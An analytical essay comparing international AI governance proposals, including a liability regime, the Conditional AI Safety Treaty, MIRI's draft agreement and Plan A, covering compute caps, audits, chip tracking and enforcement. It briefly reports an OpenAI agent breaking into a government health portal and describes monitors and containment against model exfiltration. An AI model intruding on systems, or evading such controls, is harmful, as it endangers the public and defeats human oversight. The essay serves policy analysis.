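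The first step would cover fewer developers than Aguirre probably intends. He writes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the relevant chips, so a request limited to chips "manufactured in the US" would miss many foreign developers. Covering chips that American companies design would fix this.

Greenberg asked what the measures would achieve if China ignored them. Aguirre answered that both governments would have to conclude, each for its own selfish reasons, that they could not control such AI. They could then stop their own companies and cooperate to stop everyone else. This answer conflicts with the threat to end the American pause, because a government that believed it could not control such AI would endanger itself by resuming. Other countries would therefore have reason to doubt the threat.

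### Strict liability while regulators catch up

Regulation takes time. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He proposes changing liability rules first, because courts already hold developers responsible for some of the harm they cause and legislators could clarify the law for the most dangerous systems without writing detailed technical standards.

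Keep the Future Human would treat building or running a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a US legal category that includes storing explosives. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove that the company was careless. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full damages from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The companies that created or hosted the system would be liable, but its users would not. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and in the worst cases could face criminal penalties. A judge could also order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

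A developer could return to ordinary liability, under which the victim has to prove fault, by qualifying for one of five safe harbours:

- the system's compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps
- it is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below the level of human experts
- it is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks
- it is passive, and would remain so even after modest modification
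- the developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable

The compute safe harbour requires only credible estimates from the developer, while the others require a safety case approved by an agency or accredited auditor. Aguirre hopes that most companies will build systems that qualify, and that the rest will hold back from AGI until they can control it, since their own leaders would be at risk. He doesn't rely on this for the largest dangers, because compensation is of little use after a catastrophe. In the policy chapter, he accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public.

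The compute safe harbour could undercut the tiers. If legislators set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest figure Aguirre's wording allows, it could cover GPT-5, whose training stayed below that level by Epoch AI's estimates, though counting the training of any other models that generated data for it might raise the total. A company could then use GPT-5 to run an agent strong in all three traits. The agent would be in RT-3, so the company would need approval for its safety plan, but the company could avoid strict liability by submitting a compute estimate. Legislators could prevent this by setting a much lower threshold or by denying the safe harbour to any system in RT-3.

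## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of 2025: one threshold and a pause triggered by audits

Scholefield and colleagues recommend the Conditional AI Safety Treaty at the end of their March 2025 review of earlier proposals. Unlike Aguirre's tiers, which end at 10²⁷ FLOP, the treaty sets no upper compute limit. A developer could train a model of any size unless government testers found its risk unacceptable.

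One of them, Otto Barten, had outlined the idea in Time in November 2024. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that informs the public about risks of human extinction. He took up "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended that year. These are promises to act if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. In Barten's version, states including at least the United States and China promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI comes too close to escaping human control.

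Barten thinks the condition makes the treaty easier to sign. In a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he said that a government which doubts AI will become dangerous has no rational reason to refuse, since it expects never to have to pause. This goes too far, because the treaty's audits and reporting duties would burden a sceptical government from the start. It would still give up much less than under an immediate cap.

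### A threshold without a figure

The treaty has one compute threshold, above which audits become compulsory. Scholefield and colleagues argue, as others have, that compute is the best first filter for risky models and that authorities can detect and measure it. They don't propose a value. The AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, are precedents for having a government agency revise a threshold.

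This flexibility makes it hard for a government to know what it would be agreeing to. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the treaty would have covered the 33 models that Epoch AI counted in mid-2025, while a threshold of 10²¹ could cover a university group with one server.

Ideally, the treaty would apply to companies and governments, and to both military and civilian models. It has no exemption for a joint laboratory, so an institution like MAGIC would have to pass the same audits as a private company.

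### Three audits

The first audit examines the model. At institute-approved intervals during training, testers measure its capabilities and try to make it misbehave. An institute or another public body must do some of this testing with "grey or white box" access, which lets testers look inside the model. The fullest access lets them read the model's parameters and train it further to see what it could learn to do. An ordinary user has "black box" access and sees only the model's answers. The institutes may also ask for a safety case.

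A second audit covers information security, because someone who stole a model could remove its safety filters and train it for dangerous tasks. The third looks at how the company is run, including its procedures for managing risk and its safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry for whether staff put safety first. The IAEA assesses this by visiting nuclear sites, reading documents and interviewing employees. Accredited private firms could carry out both audits. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce them soon, without waiting for a treaty, because other high-risk industries already use them.

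Cloud providers would check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses. States would check on each other through customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres and inspections. Chips that report their own location or activity could come later, if research shows that they work.

### One training run, from first report to pause

Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and an American company plans a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 rented H100s.

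The treaty has no separate register of training runs. The American institute would learn of this run from the company, which needs the institute's approval for its testing schedule, or from the cloud provider's reports once the run was under way. The treaty doesn't require a licence to start training. A private firm audits the company's security and management, but the treaty doesn't specify whether the audit must finish before training begins.

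If the institute asks for tests after every 10²⁶ FLOP, the tests happen about three weeks apart in a run of just over 100 days. The first two tests show nothing alarming. In the third, the model guides a novice through most of the steps for making a dangerous pathogen, and its safeguards are easy to get around. The institute concludes that the risk is unacceptable, and the US government must then make sure the company stops.

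Scholefield and colleagues are inconsistent about who has the power to pause. Their abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but under the provisions the institutes only make the finding and the states enforce it. A government that ignored a finding would breach the treaty, but the institutes could not stop the run themselves, and the provisions list no penalties.

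The outcome is also unclear if the third test leaves the institutes unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable. They "should be convinced" that it is, which puts the burden of proof on the company, but the duty to pause applies only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable.

The treaty has no clause on ending a pause. The company would presumably change the model or its safeguards and ask for new tests. Barten's other statements suggest two possible standards for letting it resume:

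- In Time, he wrote that companies could go on developing general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. He described this as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 review cites a different nuclear figure, an American goal of less than a 0.01% chance a year of damage to a reactor's core. In any case, nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for an AI model.
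- In the podcast interview, he said that the pause would apply when a model came close to a serious threat and alignment had "not been conclusively solved". On that standard it could last for decades.

The provisions also do not require the institutes' consent before development resumes. A government under pressure from its companies could declare the problem fixed and lift the pause on its own.

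### A finding instead of a cap

A fixed cap bans every training run above it, regardless of the model's capabilities. The conditional treaty uses compute only to determine which runs are audited, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore finish if it passed every audit, while one just above the threshold might have to stop halfway if it failed.

The treaty accounts for improvements in algorithms better than a compute cap does, because testers examine the model itself. But this helps only for models above the treaty's compute threshold, and by Epoch AI's estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed GPT-5.

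With a compute cap, everyone knows the limit in advance, whereas under the conditional treaty a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without knowing whether it would be allowed to finish. By the time of a pause, a partly trained and dangerous model would already exist, which makes the security audit important. Governments would also find it harder to check on each other. Inspectors can estimate from chips and electricity whether a data centre could have broken a compute cap, but they can't check another country's judgement about risk without seeing its test results, and perhaps the model.

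There is no agreed standard for that judgement. In 2024 Barten wrote that all existing AI was far below the level at which people could lose control. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. One institute might treat that as a sign that AI was too close to escaping control, and another as an ordinary security failure. When Barten reposted his article on a forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader complained that it left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten agreed that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

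### If the audit misses the danger

The treaty's main weakness is its dependence on the model audit. If testers miss a dangerous capability, nothing triggers a pause, and the treaty has no separate cap to limit the damage.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are immature. Rewording the prompts can change a model's score considerably, and nobody has a complete list of dangers to test for, an objection Miotti also raises. Scholefield and colleagues reply that researchers don't claim total confidence in their tests, that institutes and companies are working to improve them, and that the other audits add layers of safety.

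The extra audits of security and governance would not reveal a capability that the testers had missed, though good security makes a dangerous model harder to steal and a well-run company may respond faster when something goes wrong. A safety case might reveal one, because the developer has to argue that the model is safe. But the treaty makes safety cases optional, and according to the review, early ones will probably rely on the same evaluations.

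Barten's case for outside auditors is stronger. Speaking as a former engineer, he said in the interview that people building AI think mostly about making it more capable, and that their company shares give them another reason to release it. Public auditors would reduce that bias but would still lack reliable tests.

The same limit applies to his argument, in a comment under *New AI safety treaty paper out*, that a treaty which prevented every unsafe project would protect people even if nobody solved the alignment problem, and even if safe AI could not defend them against unsafe AI. This is true only if the auditors can recognise the unsafe projects.

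### Where earlier drafters agreed and where they split

Scholefield and colleagues found broad support for using a training compute threshold to decide which models to regulate, and for revising it as algorithms improve. Drafters often combine tests of models with rules on information security.

In the review, the proposed compute threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10²⁵ in PauseAI's proposal, a 10,000-fold difference. Miotti and Wasil would have states review their threshold at least once a year, while Heim and a co-author suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The proposals also differ on joint laboratories.

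The review found four main views on institutions:

| Approach | Supporters | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| New agency under a treaty | PauseAI, Bilge, Miotti and Wasil | States create a body to oversee the rules |
| Framework convention | Villalobos and Maas, Cass-Beggs and co-authors | States agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change |
| Certification of states | Trager and colleagues | An international body checks national rules, possibly without a treaty |
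| Existing bodies and voluntary rules | Klein and Patrick, Roberts and co-authors | States strengthen current institutions because a treaty is unlikely soon |

Scholefield and colleagues combine parts of these approaches by proposing a binding treaty that relies on existing institutes. Barten said in the interview that supporters still debate whether a network or one central organisation should decide. A network could start sooner, but the review notes that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, and a lenient institute could undermine the treaty just as a lax regulator could undermine Trager and colleagues' certificates.

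### The institutes since the treaty

In January 2026, the preprint's online record still listed only the first version, dated 18 March 2025. Barten said in May 2025 that his organisation would develop the treaty further, but it doesn't appear to have published a revised draft.

The institutes' network, founded in 2024, has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which the treaty needs, is not a member. According to the 2025 review, China has no official national institute,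 though five Chinese organisations together do similar work.

Some members have become more capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). Developers often give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed so its staff can see what the underlying system can do. Britain and Canada agreed in October to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

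But the network can't demand access to a model, and neither can the British institute, which relies on companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

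The treaty would make such access a legal duty, so the United States would have to let foreign officials examine its companies' models or persuade other states to trust its own tests. Neither looks likely soon. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A reader of *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten's summary of the paper, foresaw this difficulty in 2025 and compared it to how reluctant large polluters are to accept limits on carbon. The reader suggested that groups such as the EU, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could jointly put pressure on the leading states. They could, for example, refuse to admit models that had not passed an audit. That would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it would not stop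 a developer from training a dangerous model and using it in its own country.

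## The MIRI draft agreement of 2025: a ban above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring above 10^22

In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI staff. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. It would stop many companies before they start training a model, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets a company continue until testers find its model too dangerous.

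The MIRI draft gives two reasons for acting early. The first is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. The second is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as who trains the next one, which takes more intrusive inspections. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

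### Three bands and a limit on further training

The agreement sorts training runs by size:

| Size of the run | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Train without reporting the run or asking permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Train with approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing, unless the coalition makes an exception |

Miotti and Wasil's treaty has the same cap, but its middle tier starts at 10²¹ FLOP and leaves supervision to each state.

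A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Many of these models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. Governments can stop large modifications even though they can't stop people from using downloaded copies. With approval, a company could use 5×10²² FLOP to refine Llama 3.1 405B, but not 2×10²³.

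The draft agreement requires developers to count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so they can't stay under a limit by using less precise arithmetic. Miotti and Wasil's treaty doesn't rule this out.

Unlike Dalrymple's and Aguirre's proposals, the MIRI agreement has no rule for counting the compute behind a model that generated training data. A developer could therefore train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and count only the new run. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but a run below 10²² FLOP would not need approval. The agreement's definitions also don't specify whether compute from successive runs on one model is added together. Read literally, they would let a developer refine a model in 20 runs of 9×10²¹ FLOP without approval, although the total of 1.8×10²³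 FLOP is over the post-training limit.

### Approval from American and Chinese inspectors

Suppose a Japanese company wants to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s. Japan first reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's technical staff. The report contains the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the CTB can examine all the training data under supervision. The CTB also agrees in advance on small changes the company may make during the run.

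Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the data centre to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can demand changes. During training, the CTB can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. It can also test the finished model.

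This approval is in substance a licence, though Scher and colleagues don't call it one. The company can't begin work without it, and the CTB can halt the work afterwards. The approval covers one training run, and the agreement has no separate approval for releasing the model.

At the assumed chip speed, the training run would take about 28 hours, probably less time than the paperwork. The company would also have to show its methods to inspectors from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based, and the CTB would share information about the run with both governments. Inspectors would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices, but they could remember what they saw.

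The agreement's only grounds for refusal concern access to the data and the list of techniques. If an inspector turned the company down to protect a competitor in the inspector's own country, Japan could complain to the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China.

### Exceptions and changes to the thresholds

The CTB can exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, and the draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A medical model could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or receive near-automatic approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre's cap has no such exception. The drawback of exemptions is that the Director-General has to judge whether a large model will stay narrow.

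The CTB also proposes changes to the thresholds, and either member of the Council can veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change expires after 30 days unless both governments accept it.

Scher and colleagues value the veto because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. It also lets one government block a reduction that the other thinks urgent. They cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued and the Council deadlocked for two years, a run at the cap could produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the deadlock began. The CTB's tests of middle-band models are partly meant to reveal whether this is happening.

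### Why the cap is a twentieth of GPT-4's compute

GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the cap, and Llama 3.1 405B with 38 times the cap. But Scher and colleagues don't consider either model a threat in itself, and their agreement would let people keep using existing models.

The cap is this low mainly because algorithms have improved. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of 20 in about two years and eight or nine months, roughly the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the draft's publication. On this trend, a developer in late 2025 could have matched the original GPT-4 with 10²⁴ FLOP, or trained a much stronger model by using as much compute as GPT-4 did with the newer methods.

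DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of that, but a much smaller fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4.

The drafters also want a margin for error, because they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, so the lower threshold exempts them.

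These reasons support a low cap but not 10²⁴ specifically, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. But they explain how the numbers fit together, which Miotti does not. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may operate without monitoring, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small laboratory could therefore enter the range between the two thresholds without permission, but it would struggle to reach the banned level.

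### Tracking chips and checking their use

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, whether its chips were old or new. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has. The limit is much lower than both ControlAI's, which is equivalent to at least 100 H100s, and the 1,000 chips that Trager and colleagues suggest.

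New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. Scher guesses that about three produce the main component of nearly all AI chips. The CTB would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The status of Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would complicate any agreement with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

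Inspectors then have to check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or repeat part of a declared computation and see whether the results match.

Another method would restrict the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group processes different data, and all the groups exchange model updates after every step. Slow connections would make such training very inefficient. Groups that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate, so they could continue almost as before. The method would fail if researchers found ways to train models efficiently over slow connections, which is one reason the agreement restricts research on distributed training.

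If the CTB can't establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. This could affect many data centres at first. Scher and colleagues think today's chips are too easy to tamper with for remote monitoring, so a facility would need inspectors on site until better technology is available. They expect secure monitoring features in chips to take another two to five years to develop.

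### The restrictions on research

The agreement is unusual among these blueprints in restricting research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on distributed training, the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or greatly reduce the compute required. A division of the CTB would classify each kind of work as either "banned" or "controlled", meaning that governments would monitor it. Member states could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

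Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the compute limits would soon fail without it. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors needed to watch would shrink to a third of its size each year. The limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. On those figures, an ordinary home computer would need monitoring within five years, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even if it is possible.

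Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need very little compute, so the draft lets the CTB extend the restrictions beyond machine learning.

The exemption for applications would be hard to apply. The transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, which looks like a specific application. A regulator reading that paper before publication would have had to foresee that the design would work for many other tasks.

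A brief search in October 2026 found no published critique of the agreement from outside MIRI, though one may exist. Scher, its lead author, said in August 2025 that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points. The proposed methods include interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and auditors placed inside companies. He called this a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure it would work.

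Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, which gives some hope of keeping track of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and hardware companies employ around a million, though most of those do no relevant research. A few people working on an unconventional idea with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

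American law is another obstacle. Scher says it is unclear whether a research ban would be constitutional, because courts treat some scientific publication and computer code as protected speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A later dispute over encryption software also ended without a Supreme Court decision.

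How long the agreement can last therefore depends heavily on its restrictions on research, which are the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want legal, paid work, so ending funding and publication would slow progress even if a few continued in secret. That seems right, and slower progress would keep the compute limits effective for longer. But the argument doesn't give the United States or China much assurance about secret government projects, where researchers would also have legal, paid work.

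Scher also warned that if AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have to watch how people used existing models instead of keeping track of a few thousand experts. His team judged in August 2025 that no existing model was obviously capable enough for this to matter. The agreement would need a new judgement about the models released since then.

### What happens if a member cheats

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge of the agreement because the two countries lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps two years.

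Both governments would fund the CTB and sit on the Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would act only by consensus, which would cause problems when a member is under suspicion.

Any member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Council agrees, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country must accept up to 20 such inspections a year. The host must approve the inspectors. The United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each veto inspections of their own sites, so the mechanism would work only against other countries, such as Canada or India.

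If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force. But the Council decides by consensus, so a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

The two rivals would therefore rely mainly on their own intelligence services. The agreement gives both everything the CTB learns and forbids either to interfere with the other's satellites and similar monitoring. It also protects whistleblowers and obliges member states to offer them asylum. These measures may be enough to catch a large secret data centre, which needs as much electricity as a town. Scher and colleagues are less confident about detecting clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

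### States outside the coalition

A state that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, while members could keep using theirs under supervision. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, ban travel or appeal to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, coalition members could sabotage a target's computers or bomb its data centres. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance, like those former enemies have formed against a common threat. Any member could act on "credible evidence", and in an emergency could do so without trying other measures first. The attacking member would have to explain the attack publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over.

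The Council reviews each attack, usually after it happens, and the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a state outside the agreement has not promised this and might respond to a strike on its data centre as it would to any other attack.

A state that wanted to leave the coalition would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small state might comply under pressure, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do so. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

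### The draft published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same compute thresholds as the draft agreement and much of the same wording. It differs mainly in who makes decisions. A new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would run the regime under a council of 15 states. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten to states elected for two years.

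| | Draft published with the book | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority of 15 states | By consensus of the United States and China |
| Approval in the middle band | ISIA; silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
| Information about approved runs | Stays with ISIA unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
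| Exceptions for safe uses | Two-thirds of the council | CTB, unless either government vetoes them |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the United States and China |

The book's draft would let inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre even if that country's government objected. It would also spare the Japanese company from sharing its methods with two foreign governments. But the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on national security, which makes it harder to persuade the two countries whose participation matters most. The 30-day rule helps developers less than it seems to, because ISIA can extend the deadline repeatedly, although states may appeal.

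Its restrictions on research are broader, covering any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use, as well as all research on AI outside machine learning. An engineer who found a cheaper way to run a chatbot might need permission. The November agreement covers only work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This restricts less harmless research, but officials would find it harder to judge which work is covered.

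Scher and colleagues also wrote a version of the paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It keeps the thresholds and the American–Chinese council but leaves out the agreement's text and refers readers to the full report. It cites a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

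### The costs that the drafters accept

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end America's technological lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and centralise computing. They answer that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, perhaps leaving as few as one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a certain loss of freedom now for protection against a distant danger.

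MIRI's researchers admit that a secret state project could still succeed, and that the plan relies on AI progress continuing to need large amounts of compute. In 2025 they saw early signs that reasoning models were changing this. A developer could make an existing model more capable by running it for longer, without approaching 10²² FLOP of new training.

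## Plan A (2026): a US–China deal that sorts data centres instead of models

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario. Plan A would let progress towards superintelligence continue under supervision, with superintelligence arriving in about 2040, whereas the MIRI agreement would halt that progress. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

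In the new scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo and five co-authors call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), they put the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5–20%. American and Chinese officials agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, which is far less than such a deal would require.

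### The four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

- Buy time. Governments forbid a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems that do AI research, so progress continues every year but at a more ordinary pace.
- Publish the research. Companies reveal how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters.
- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach a similar level. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two principles, because companies that are behind can copy published methods and have time to catch up.
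- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began are destroyed.

The last principle deals with the chips that would accumulate during any long slowdown. If the deal failed after several years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute and go even faster than before. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could hold a kill switch for its rival's chips, or both could build their data centres where the rival can easily reach them. The United States might build in Mongolia, on China's border, and China might build in Canada.

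### Finding the chips and auditing the data centres

Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't listed as an author. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would bring nearly all AI chips under joint supervision. They would start with new chips, ordering the few firms that design and make them to supply only licensed customers, and sending inspectors to check.

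Next they would look for existing chips, using sales records to trace those outside the largest data centres. Alexander reports an estimate that each country could find 98.5% of the other's chips. All the chips found would go into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

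The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of compute. Suppose a country has 10 million H100s and hides 150,000 of them. At the chip speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, the hidden chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. Plan A can't rule out a secret project of that size. It relies on the project falling behind the declared data centres, which would have more than 60 times as much compute. Alexander says the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need over a decade to reach a runaway rise in capability.

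In *Executive summary*, a Substack outline of the scenario, countries declare their compute, all new training stops, and training resumes under the transparency rules after long negotiations. During the pause, data centres could keep serving customers if auditors could confirm that they weren't training new models.

That technology doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, thinks a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

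### Public research and private customers

Plan A treats a data centre differently depending on its use. In a frontier training centre, nearly everything is public, including the models' design, training methods and alignment techniques. Anyone can see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, and can run any experiment they can run, according to *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Model weights stay secret, even from the researchers, and so do customers' data.

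The METR employee says this would help outside evaluators a great deal. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained it. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. Under Plan A, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. Regulators could also use broader rules, because researchers at rival companies would notice when a company broke the spirit of a rule.

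Kokotajlo says that data centres serving customers would keep their users' conversations private. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on a forum, the plan limits how much computing can run with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider keeps no record of what users ask or receive. The worldwide limit is the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about one large cluster today. The equivalent of up to 100 million H100s could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. If all three categories were full, the strongest guarantee would cover about one millionth of the total.

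### Who sets the pace

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train the models and sell access to them. The models' capabilities would have to stay under a ceiling, which the two governments would raise together at the same rate. Other countries would join later in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

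Each country would supervise its own companies while the others watched, with no global regulator. A new training method would be legal until governments agreed to ban it. The AI Futures Project's summary, as quoted by the METR employee, is that if a country dislikes what someone is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

The scenario gives an example from 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning after release. The method would be very lucrative, but it would undermine safety cases, which depend on testing a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators and outside assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, a method is banned everywhere once most nations, "weighted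 by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities. By then AI systems match the best human experts, and large numbers of them work on the alignment problem inside sealed data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. Alexander thinks these precautions could contain systems at this level but not a superintelligence.

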